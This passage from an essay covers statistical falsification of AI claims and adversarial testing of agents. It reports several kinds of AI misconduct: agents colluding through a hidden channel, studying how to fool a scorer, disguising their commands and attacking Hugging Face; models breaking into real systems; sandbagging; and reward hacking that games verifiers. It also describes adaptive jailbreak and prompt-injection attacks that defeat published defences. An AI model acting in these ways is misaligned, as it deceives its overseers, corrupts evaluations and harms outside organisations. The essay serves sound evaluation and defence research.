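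e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is between 0 and 1.

With κ = ½ this becomes e = 1/(2√p). If the null is true and p is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average of e is exactly 1. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05. The e-values are 5, 2.5 and 2.24, and their product is 28. This exceeds 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, so the tester can reject the null hypothesis.

This flexibility means each test contributes less evidence. A single test would need a p-value of 0.000625 or lower to reach an e-value of 20, and any p-value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1, which reduces the total.

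### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER around this method. A typical hypothesis is that a certain gene regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The null hypothesis is that the gene does not regulate it. POPPER tries to refute the null, not the researcher's hypothesis, and "validates" the hypothesis if the null falls. It works as follows:

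1. A design agent proposes something measurable that should be absent if the null is true, such as a correlation between the activity of the gene and that of interleukin-2 across tissues. It sees the names and columns of the available datasets but not the data.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis. POPPER discards low-scoring tests and asks for another.
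3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the running total.
5. If the total reaches 1/α, POPPER rejects the null and stops. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a limit of three or five.

Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so their threshold is 10, and the example above would have stopped at 12.5 after two tests. Their published totals match the formula with κ = ½. In a run on the gene ZAP70, the first test gave p = 1, which halved the total to 0.5, and the second gave p = 0.0088, which raised it to 2.67. The fourth gave p = 0.00047, which raised it to 30.78. That total matches the formula only if the third test, which has no p-value in the published table, also halved the total, so a test that can't run counts slightly against the hypothesis.

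Because the null is reversed, a total that never reaches 10 means only that POPPER failed to reject the null, perhaps because the data were poor. It does not refute the hypothesis. Yet the prompt for the agent that writes the summary tells it to conclude "False" in such cases, when "undecided" would be more accurate.

### How often POPPER is wrong

Huang and colleagues measured errors by shuffling the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained, then counting how many hypotheses POPPER still validated. They measured power, the share of true hypotheses validated, on the original data. Each cell below gives the percentage of false hypotheses validated, then the percentage of true ones.

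| Method | Six fields, from biology to economics | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 / 63.8 | 8.2 / 58.0 | 8.5 / 59.1 |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4 / 61.0 | 34.0 / 89.7 | 30.0 / 71.7 |
| P-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1 / 74.1 | 26.4 / 80.0 | 17.3 / 65.0 |
| A single agent that reasons and runs code | 7.8 / 38.3 | 0 / 1.0 | 0 / 2.0 |

POPPER's error rates are close to the intended 10%, and its power is much higher than the single agent's. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes independent tests and doesn't allow optional stopping, so both the e-values and the relevance checker seem to matter. These results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER validated 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses, because the mathematical guarantee holds only if the agents design and run valid tests.

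Shuffled data probably make false hypotheses too easy to reject. A gene that does not regulate interleukin-2 may still be active in the same immune tissues, and that pattern could produce a false positive. Shuffling removes the pattern, so the error rate could be higher for false hypotheses tested on real data.

Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine biologists and bioinformaticians, each of whom tested two hypotheses. POPPER's error rate and power were similar to theirs, but it finished 9.7 times faster while running 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The speed difference is convincing, but the evidence for similar accuracy is weak because only nine of the hypotheses were false, so a single mistake would change the human error rate by 11 percentage points.

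When POPPER validates a hypothesis from the first column of the table, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 63.8/10.3, or about 6. If POPPER tested the 100 false and 10 true claims from earlier, it would validate about ten false ones and six true ones, so only 38% of the validated claims would be true. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if every hypothesis submitted were false, every validated one would be false too, even with the error rate under control.

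### When the tests do not fit the hypothesis

POPPER's published false positive concerns the gene RAB39A. The first two tests found little. For the third, the design agent proposed testing whether genetic variants near the gene were linked to immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead tested whether the variants were linked to the activity of RAB39A in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. They were (p = 2.81 × 10⁻¹³), but that result is not evidence about interleukin-2. It still raised the total to about a million. Bringing the total back below 10 would have taken 17 more tests with a p-value of 1, and POPPER had already stopped.

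POPPER can also reach the right answer through a bad test. It correctly validated the gene LCP2 with a total of 22.68, nearly all of it from a test showing that LCP2 is more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. In the RAB39A run, the design agent had rejected this kind of test because a gene can be active in immune tissues for other reasons. The written summary of the LCP2 run also cited a strong correlation from a test that never ran and physical interactions from a test that found none.

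In a third run, on the gene GRAP2, all four tests used the same table of gene activity, and three of them tested the correlation between GRAP2 and interleukin-2 in slightly different ways. Their e-values multiplied to 20.94, though the first was only 2.84. The guarantee requires each e-value to be valid given everything already seen, and a second test of the same correlation on the same data doesn't meet that condition. Over a few tests this may do little harm, because the conversion from p-values to e-values is conservative. Repeating exactly the same test five times would still reject a true null just under 10% of the time, but with twenty repeats the rate would be about 20%.

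Fa and Culjak praise POPPER for having agents try to refute hypotheses but object that its experiments are all statistical analyses of existing data. An agent can't learn from such data what would happen to interleukin-2 if someone switched RAB39A off. For example, the correct answers in the interleukin-2 benchmark came from a laboratory study that switched genes on and off in human T cells. Reanalysis can still help decide which hypotheses to test in the laboratory, although at POPPER's statistical power it would drop about four in ten of the true ones.

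Huang and colleagues designed POPPER to accept new experiments as well, but their implementation relies on stored data. Li and colleagues later used a version of the idea as one of three aids for agents that could run new experiments in a simulated world. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential hypothesis testing to the verifiers that judge agents' work. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of POPPER's error rates, successful or failed.

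### Error budgets, fresh tests and registration

A harness that tests many claims can set its threshold for the whole batch. For 110 claims and α = 0.1, the strictest common rule accepts a claim only if its e-value is at least 110/0.1 = 1,100, which keeps the chance of accepting even one false claim below 10%. A less strict rule limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false claims among those accepted. It accepts the k claims with the largest e-values if the smallest of those values is at least 1,100/k. To accept five claims, for example, each would need an e-value of at least 220. Huang and colleagues suggested this extension but did not test it.

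Agents often produce claims one after another, with no fixed total. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) handles this with SAFFRON, a procedure that starts with an error budget, uses some of it on each test, and adjusts the threshold as results come in. Revised versions of one claim can share a budget in a similar way. With a 5% budget, a harness could allow 2.5% for the first version, 1.25% for the second, and half as much for each later one, which would raise the e-value threshold from 40 to 80 to 160. A proposer could make any number of revisions, but each would need stronger evidence than the last.

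None of this helps once proposers have fitted the test. Suppose 1,000 programs guess at random on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. They average 50 correct answers, but the best will typically get about 66. If a developer keeps that program and reports its score, the program will seem to have learned something, but it would get only about 50 right on 100 new questions. An agent that revises its work after each score can produce the same effect gradually. As Bertran and colleagues note, repeated analysis of one dataset can lead to overfitting even when no single step looks wrong.

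The remedy is to score the final version once, on a test that was not used to develop it. Li and colleagues measured their results before they published the hidden law of their simulated world. Agents tested after publication may have seen the law in training, so a high score would mean less. Refuters that write new inputs for every program, as ARBITER does, stay useful for longer, although a proposer tested against the same refuter often enough could learn which inputs it tends to try.

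Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist yet when researchers register their plan. But if an experiment uses an already released language model, a researcher can try prompts until one gives a significant result, and only then register that prompt as the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for the next model instead, which the researcher can't have queried yet.

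For work on existing data and models, the best substitute is a complete log. Miao and colleagues could see where their agents' bias entered only because the system had saved all 100 analyses from each run, including the 99 the agent did not report. The harness should write this log automatically and include abandoned claims, because a proposer that chooses which attempts to register can select among them just as it selects among results.

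## Testing an agent's behaviour, including agents that recognise the test

Unlike a claim, an agent can change its behaviour in response to an attack. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a customer-service agent will leak a home address. As the agent reads the attacker's messages, it may notice that the customer, the address and the shop are invented. If it then leaks nothing, it may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

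### Building the situation and defining failure

To test behaviour, the refuter has to build a situation in which the agent could misbehave. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Each case refutes the claim that the model never behaves that way. But the cases are weak evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary work, because researchers design such scenarios to bring the behaviour out.

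Attacks on agents in everyday use mostly take two forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the agent do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will follow them instead of the user's.

The judge also needs a rule for what counts as failure, and even an obvious-looking rule can leave gaps. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress that it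 later walked back, said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it excuses them only if nothing they saw suggested that the systems were real. A tester could settle this beforehand with a rule that an agent fails if it continues after finding evidence that a system belongs to an outsider.

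### Fixed lists, adaptive attackers and competitions

The easiest way to attack an agent is to run a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had tested their defences with fixed lists or weak automated attacks and reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues used attacks that adapted to each defence, most of the success rates rose above 90%.

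Their automated attackers propose some attacks, run them against the target, score how close each came to the goal, and use the best ones to produce the next batch. One version used a language model to suggest changes, and another trained the attacking model on its own scores. The table gives results for some of the defences.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
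|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags suspicious text | 71% |

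The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1% against the two defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A developer who saw only those figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Developers often use known attacks to design defences of this kind, so a fixed list tests the defences on much the same attacks they were built to resist.

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 people. The participants beat every defence they faced, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time. This shows that an agent can survive a good automated attacker and still have weaknesses that people can find. It doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker,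 because the comparison was between hundreds of people and one program.

Competitions also show how much the number of attempts matters. In 2025 the company Gray Swan ran a public contest against 22 AI agents, which Zou and colleagues describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 60,000, or about 3.3%, succeeded. Yet nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the tested behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. These findings are compatible, because if each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 29% in ten attempts and 97% in a hundred. This calculation is only a rough guide, since participants learn from their failures and their attempts are therefore not independent.

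Newer attackers keep what they learn from one target and use it on the next, as Mao and colleagues' system did with coding agents. Its 47% success rate can't be compared with the 90% in *The Attacker Moves Second*, because Mao and colleagues allowed one attempt per new task, while Nasr and colleagues deliberately put no tight limit on computing power. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break the defence at all. GCG, a well-known automated attack they describe, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to tune one short piece of text.

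An agent that withstood such an attacker would have much better evidence in its favour than one that passed a fixed list. It is hard to say how much better, because none of the 12 defences held. We therefore can't estimate from these experiments how often the attacker fails against a robust defence, and the maximum strength of the evidence depends on that rate.

### Counting attempts

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by researchers at Microsoft, attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and are measured accurately. Many published comparisons fail the first condition because they count attempts differently.

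One of the paper's examples is a study that compared two jailbreaking methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response to each harmful request, and the attack succeeded if the judge found that response harmful. The second method, GCG, got a single response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is

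1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

So the first method could have won by a wide margin without being any better at each attempt.

The researchers reran part of that study to see where the advantage came from. For most settings, a single response was harmful about 20% of the time. The chance of at least one harmful response in 49 rose with the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random as it increases. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed on each try, but gave others a small chance where they had practically none. Over many tries, even a small chance per try makes at least one success likely.

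They then sent harmful requests without any attack to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response was harmful. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods gave each about 50 tries. The best method reached 88% on that model, and most stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so their results are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who reports the best of many attempts should first show that the attack beats simply repeating the request.

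Counting attempts differently can even reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose an attacker targets three agents on a large set of tasks. Each attempt against agent A has a 1% chance of succeeding, whatever the task. Each attempt against agent B has a 2% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Attempts against agent C always succeed on 10% of the tasks and never on the others. The table gives the share of tasks on which the attacker succeeds at least once.

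| Attempts per task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 392 | 98% | 50% | 10% |

Agent C looks ten times as vulnerable as Agent A with one attempt per task, but a sixth as vulnerable with a hundred. Agents A and B are equally vulnerable on a single attempt but differ widely after a hundred, so an average single-attempt rate can't be used to predict the results after a hundred attempts.

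The right number of attempts depends on the attacker the tester has in mind. If the attacker can email an agent every day without being noticed, they get many tries, and the lower rows are the better guide. If the first failed attempt alerts a security team, the top row is the better guide. A tester who records the result of every attempt on every task lets readers calculate the figures for both cases.

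### Goals, judges and access

Two tests with the same number of attempts may still set different goals. The earlier comparison of 17 methods used 160 requests that were supposed to be harmful, and models complied with between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. Many of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so these rates don't necessarily mean the models were very unsafe. The Microsoft researchers found that complying with one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with seven would be borderline, and complying with two would clearly break no rule. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% in that category and treated it as a sign of weak protection.

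Errors by the judge can make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true attack success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

t × α + f × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives an example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. For the first system, the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 60%. For the second, it counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures, which gives 46%. A tester who checks only the judge's overall accuracy would miss that its errors caused the 14-point gap. Testers should therefore measure, separately for each system, how often the judge misses real successes and how often it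 counts failures as successes.

The researchers cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Attacks can cause similar errors. A string of nonsense, for example, may make a model give a confused reply that the judge counts as harmful even though it would help nobody.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about a defence. MELON, a defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs an agent twice and compares its actions to find injected instructions. The automated attack beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% with full knowledge. For some of the detectors, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider might not get. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, which is sensible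 because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. But a success rate measured under this assumption isn't directly comparable to one from an attacker who saw only the agent's replies.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an agent's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. The agent may recognise a test from clues in a benchmark or an attacker's messages, such as invented names, a suspiciously convenient chance to misbehave, or a task described in its training data.

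*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The human baseline was 92%, and guessing would give 50%. Those models are now several generations old. The 83% measures what a model can work out when asked, not how often it considers the question during a task or changes its behaviour as a result.

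More recent assessments treat evaluation awareness as an unsolved problem. In March, the independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that such awareness might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of the model's alignment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

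A tester can search an agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this finds only suspicions that the agent writes down. Training may also teach an agent to do well on alignment tests even if it never recognises a particular test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that it is hard to tell from companies' reported benchmark results whether this has happened.

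Recognising a test doesn't always improve an agent's behaviour. In the Anthropic incidents, the models had good reason to think they were in a simulation, and they broke into real systems. An agent could be less careful if it believes that nothing is real, so a tester who sees misbehaviour can't assume that the agent would do the same in real work.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents investigated in much greater detail how their test worked. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use one specified vulnerability to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

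OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to break in the required way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

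Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and mistakenly concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag the wrong way. This belief shaped much of what they did next. Groups of agents studied how to trick the scorer, replace the target programs, or alter the record of their actions. Some gave up their chance of passing so that the others could learn how the scorer responded.

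The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning how the scorer worked motivated the agents more than stealing solutions did. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Their reasoning shows that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task.

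These agents certainly recognised that they were in an evaluation, but this didn't make them behave well. They tried to satisfy the scorer they imagined and treated the rules as an obstacle. If that scorer had looked only for polite refusals, agents of this kind might have refused politely, and a tester would have had trouble telling them from agents with no inclination to cheat.

The incident also weakens the evidence testers normally rely on. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contained commands that the agents had disguised, so the record showed something other than what had run. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, which is one reason the investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives.

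Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more text than three people could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents involved in the incident ran on the same model. The analysing agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. If the analysing agents also misrepresented what they found, the investigators might not have noticed.

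The main facts are still well supported, because the investigators had the message board itself and checked that their transcripts covered over 90% of the agents' activity on it. The investigation is much weaker evidence of how common such behaviour is, because it examined one incident and OpenAI selected the transcripts of agents that had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the attack.

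### Sandbagging

An agent that recognises a test of its abilities may do worse on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Real sandbagging is hard to study because nobody knows which models do it, so Taylor, Black and colleagues created known cases in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team trained five models, two of which would underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To show that the ability was still there, each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The other three models were harmless, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. A blue team then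 had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught one of the two sandbaggers, which were hiding their abilities, but missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

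Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, caused most of the trouble. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Some odd behaviour in the harmless models also looked suspicious.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained them on correct solutions to the test's own questions, and a single example was enough to bring out every sandbagger's full ability. A large jump after one example suggests the model already had the ability, since one example can't teach much. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But training sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

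Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, but are more cautious about using it to detect sandbagging. A developer can train the model on a few correct examples and treat the higher score as the model's ability, without knowing why the first score was low. The examples have to come from the same test, because training on other tests didn't work.

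The method may be less effective against a model that sandbags because of goals it developed in training. Taylor and colleagues expect such models to be harder to bring back to full performance than models with a password. But a real sandbagger might reveal itself by reasoning about its plan in writing, which the models in the game had no need to do. The game also used tests with clear right answers, and correct examples may be hard to get for open-ended work such as research. The experiment can't provide a detection rate because it had only ten models, across a trial game and the final game, and one blue team.

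### What a pass shows if the agent may have recognised the test

Suppose an agent misbehaves with probability p when it doesn't recognise a test, and always behaves well when it does. If it recognises a share r of the trials, the failure rate the tester sees is

p × (1 − r).

After 300 trials with no failures, the upper 95% bound on this observed rate is about 1%. The bound on p, the rate that matters in real use, is 1/(1 − r) times as high.

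| Share of trials recognised | Upper bound on p after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | No useful bound |

If the agent recognises 90% of 300 trials as tests, the tester has in effect run only 30. Running more trials can make up for this as long as some go unrecognised. But if every trial shares a feature that gives the test away, the agent will recognise them all, and no number of trials will help. The tester also has to estimate the share of trials the agent recognises, and counting how often it mentions being tested will probably give too low a figure.

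The most direct remedy is to make the test more realistic, for example by using real files, real tools and requests copied from actual work. A tester can check how realistic it is by asking a capable model to sort test transcripts from real ones. If the model does no better than chance, the target agent probably can't tell them apart either, unless it is more capable or uses clues the model didn't look for. Some opportunities, such as a chance to break into a hospital's computers, are too dangerous to make real, and an agent may well notice that the most dangerous opportunities are always fake.

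Testers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to recognise a state such as deception. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly indicated deception across many tests of one sandbagger, where the black-box methods had failed. But they raised false alarms on harmless models, partly because of the double negatives, and the blue team had trouble deciding how much to trust them. Testers therefore need to calibrate a probe like any other refuter.

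A third approach is to compare test results with records of what agents do at work. If an agent misbehaves equally often in both, recognising the test is probably not changing its behaviour. Records contain plenty of realistic situations, but the failures in them are hard to find, as Anthropic's search for further incidents shows. That search covered mostly training and testing records. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four incidents and missed the other because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

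Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Four incidents are a small test of the search's detection rate. Finding all four is compatible with a rate as low as 47%, since a search with that rate would find all four 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these incidents when it designed the search, so the detection rate for unknown incidents could be even lower.

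### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic draws on evidence of this kind to argue that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment is low. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm if it occurred.

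Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

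The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. In Mayo's terms, the claim that the risk is low agreed with the data but had not passed a severe test. They could still agree with the conclusion because they had another reason to believe it.

The review was a fairly light test, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for the review. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

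An argument from limited capability is useful when agents may recognise tests, because an agent that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever it intends. But developers learn what a model can do largely by testing it, so the argument depends on how well they guard against sandbagging. Everyday use gives some protection, because a model that hid a general skill such as programming would have to do poor work for millions of users or be good at telling when nobody was measuring it. A narrow skill that few people ask for would be much easier to hide.

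Developers also have to make the argument again for every more capable model. Cotra says that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months, and that companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or falsify. A developer that relies on limited capability could start by naming the tests it depends on, the scores at which the argument would no longer hold, and the training it will use to bring out hidden ability before running those tests.

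## How a test harness is attacked and repaired in rounds

Like a refuter, a verifier (the program that scores an agent's work) can mistakenly pass faulty work or reject sound work. An agent is reward hacking when it exploits a verifier's tendency to pass faulty work, earning the score without doing the task.

This has already distorted published results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the official fixes from the projects' version histories.

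### Why judges and warnings are not enough

One response is to look for reward hacking after a run. Terminal-Bench is a widely used benchmark in which agents type commands to carry out tasks such as debugging code. Its maintainers announced in their *leaderboard integrity update* that a judge agent would check every passing run, and that runs with reward hacking would score zero.

A judge can miss hacks, though. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the records of 3,632 runs with reward hacking and 2,352 honest runs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest runs, it caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agents' reasoning and 44% when it saw only their actions and the results.

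Another response is to tell agents not to cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, put the solution and the tests in a folder inside each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and logged every access. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions lowered the rate to 15.9%, and an explicit ban on reading the folder lowered it to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general warning raised the rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the explicit ban lowered it only to 16.3%. An explicit ban also covers only shortcuts the designer already knows about.

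These rates leave out any other kind of cheating, because the log covers only the planted files. But the rates from runs without a warning may include agents that saw nothing wrong with reading the files, since the note in the folder describes its contents but doesn't forbid reading them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

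### How many tasks are exploitable

If judges and warnings both leave gaps, the verifier itself needs a falsification test. Two audits measured how many verifiers would fail such a test: *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026).

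Both describe the same procedure. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 received tasks from five benchmarks and instructions to pass the verifier without doing the work. They could not read the verifier's code. A judge model then removed the runs in which the agent solved the task honestly. This step matters because agents often ignore the instruction to cheat. In the runs that Bercovich and colleagues released, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of its attack attempts.

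| | June audit | October audit |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 1,968 | 1,860 |
| Exploitable tasks | 323 (16%) | 409 (22%) |
| Exploitable tasks from SETA | 238 | 238 |
| Exploitable tasks from the other four benchmarks | 85 | 171 |
| Exploitable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13 of 89 | 47 of 89 |
| Successful attack runs | 3,632 | 3,632 |

The numbers of tasks examined differ because some benchmarks share tasks. Bercovich and colleagues, who describe the same collection, note that one pair of benchmarks shares 88 tasks and another shares 20. Counting these 108 tasks once instead of twice reduces the total from 1,968 to 1,860. With the smaller total, the June figure would be 17%.

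The difference in exploitable tasks is harder to explain. It can't come from extra attacks, because both audits report the same number of successful runs by the same models. The number of exploitable tasks in SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, is also the same in both. The whole difference comes from the other four benchmarks, where the count doubled, and neither paper explains why.

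*Terminal Wrench* gives a third count of 331. It first found 395 candidate tasks, then attacked those again and kept the ones it could confirm. Skipping the confirmation step would not by itself explain the count of 409, since there were only 395 candidates. Until someone explains the 409, "about one task in six" is the safer summary, because *Terminal Wrench* roughly agrees with it and documents how each task was confirmed.

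In 62% of the successful runs, the agent submitted something that passed every test but contained no real logic. Other common attacks were fabricating the expected output, reading the answers or the verifier, and replacing tools the verifier relied on. Many tasks were open to several unrelated attacks. In a SETA task about setting up a virtual display, agents passed with fake software packages, a fake process or a fake display tool, so a repair that blocked one would have left the other two.

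An attacker that can read the benchmark's code finds far more to exploit. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a coding agent that studies a benchmark's code, lists its flaws and writes an exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and earned near-perfect scores on nine of the ten, including Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. The gap between this result and the audits' one task in six arises at least partly because BenchJack looks for a flaw in the shared test harness, while the agents in the audits attacked tasks one at a time without seeing the code.

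Wang and colleagues then had another agent patch each benchmark. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked the patched versions, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Benchmarks that run the agent and the verifier in the same environment remained highly exploitable, because blocking one route leaves many others. On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%, and to zero on two of them. BenchJack was also the attacker in the final check, so the zeros don't show how a different attacker would have done.

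### The hacker–fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues turned these rounds into a procedure with three language-model agents. The hacker is the refuter, and the claim it tries to refute is that only honest work can pass the verifier. The fixer repairs the verifier, and the solver checks that honest work still passes. Before the first round, the solver gets up to four attempts at the original task, and the researchers drop any task it can't pass. Each round then works as follows:

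1. **Attack.** The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the task. It has three attempts, and before the second and third it can read summaries of its earlier failures.
2. **Patch.** The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and edits the verifier to block it. If it decides that the hacker actually solved the task, it can say so and leave the verifier alone.
3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the patched task honestly. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the harness discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

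When all three attacks in a round fail, the loop ends and the harness labels the verifier robust against the current hacker. The loop also ends after ten rounds.

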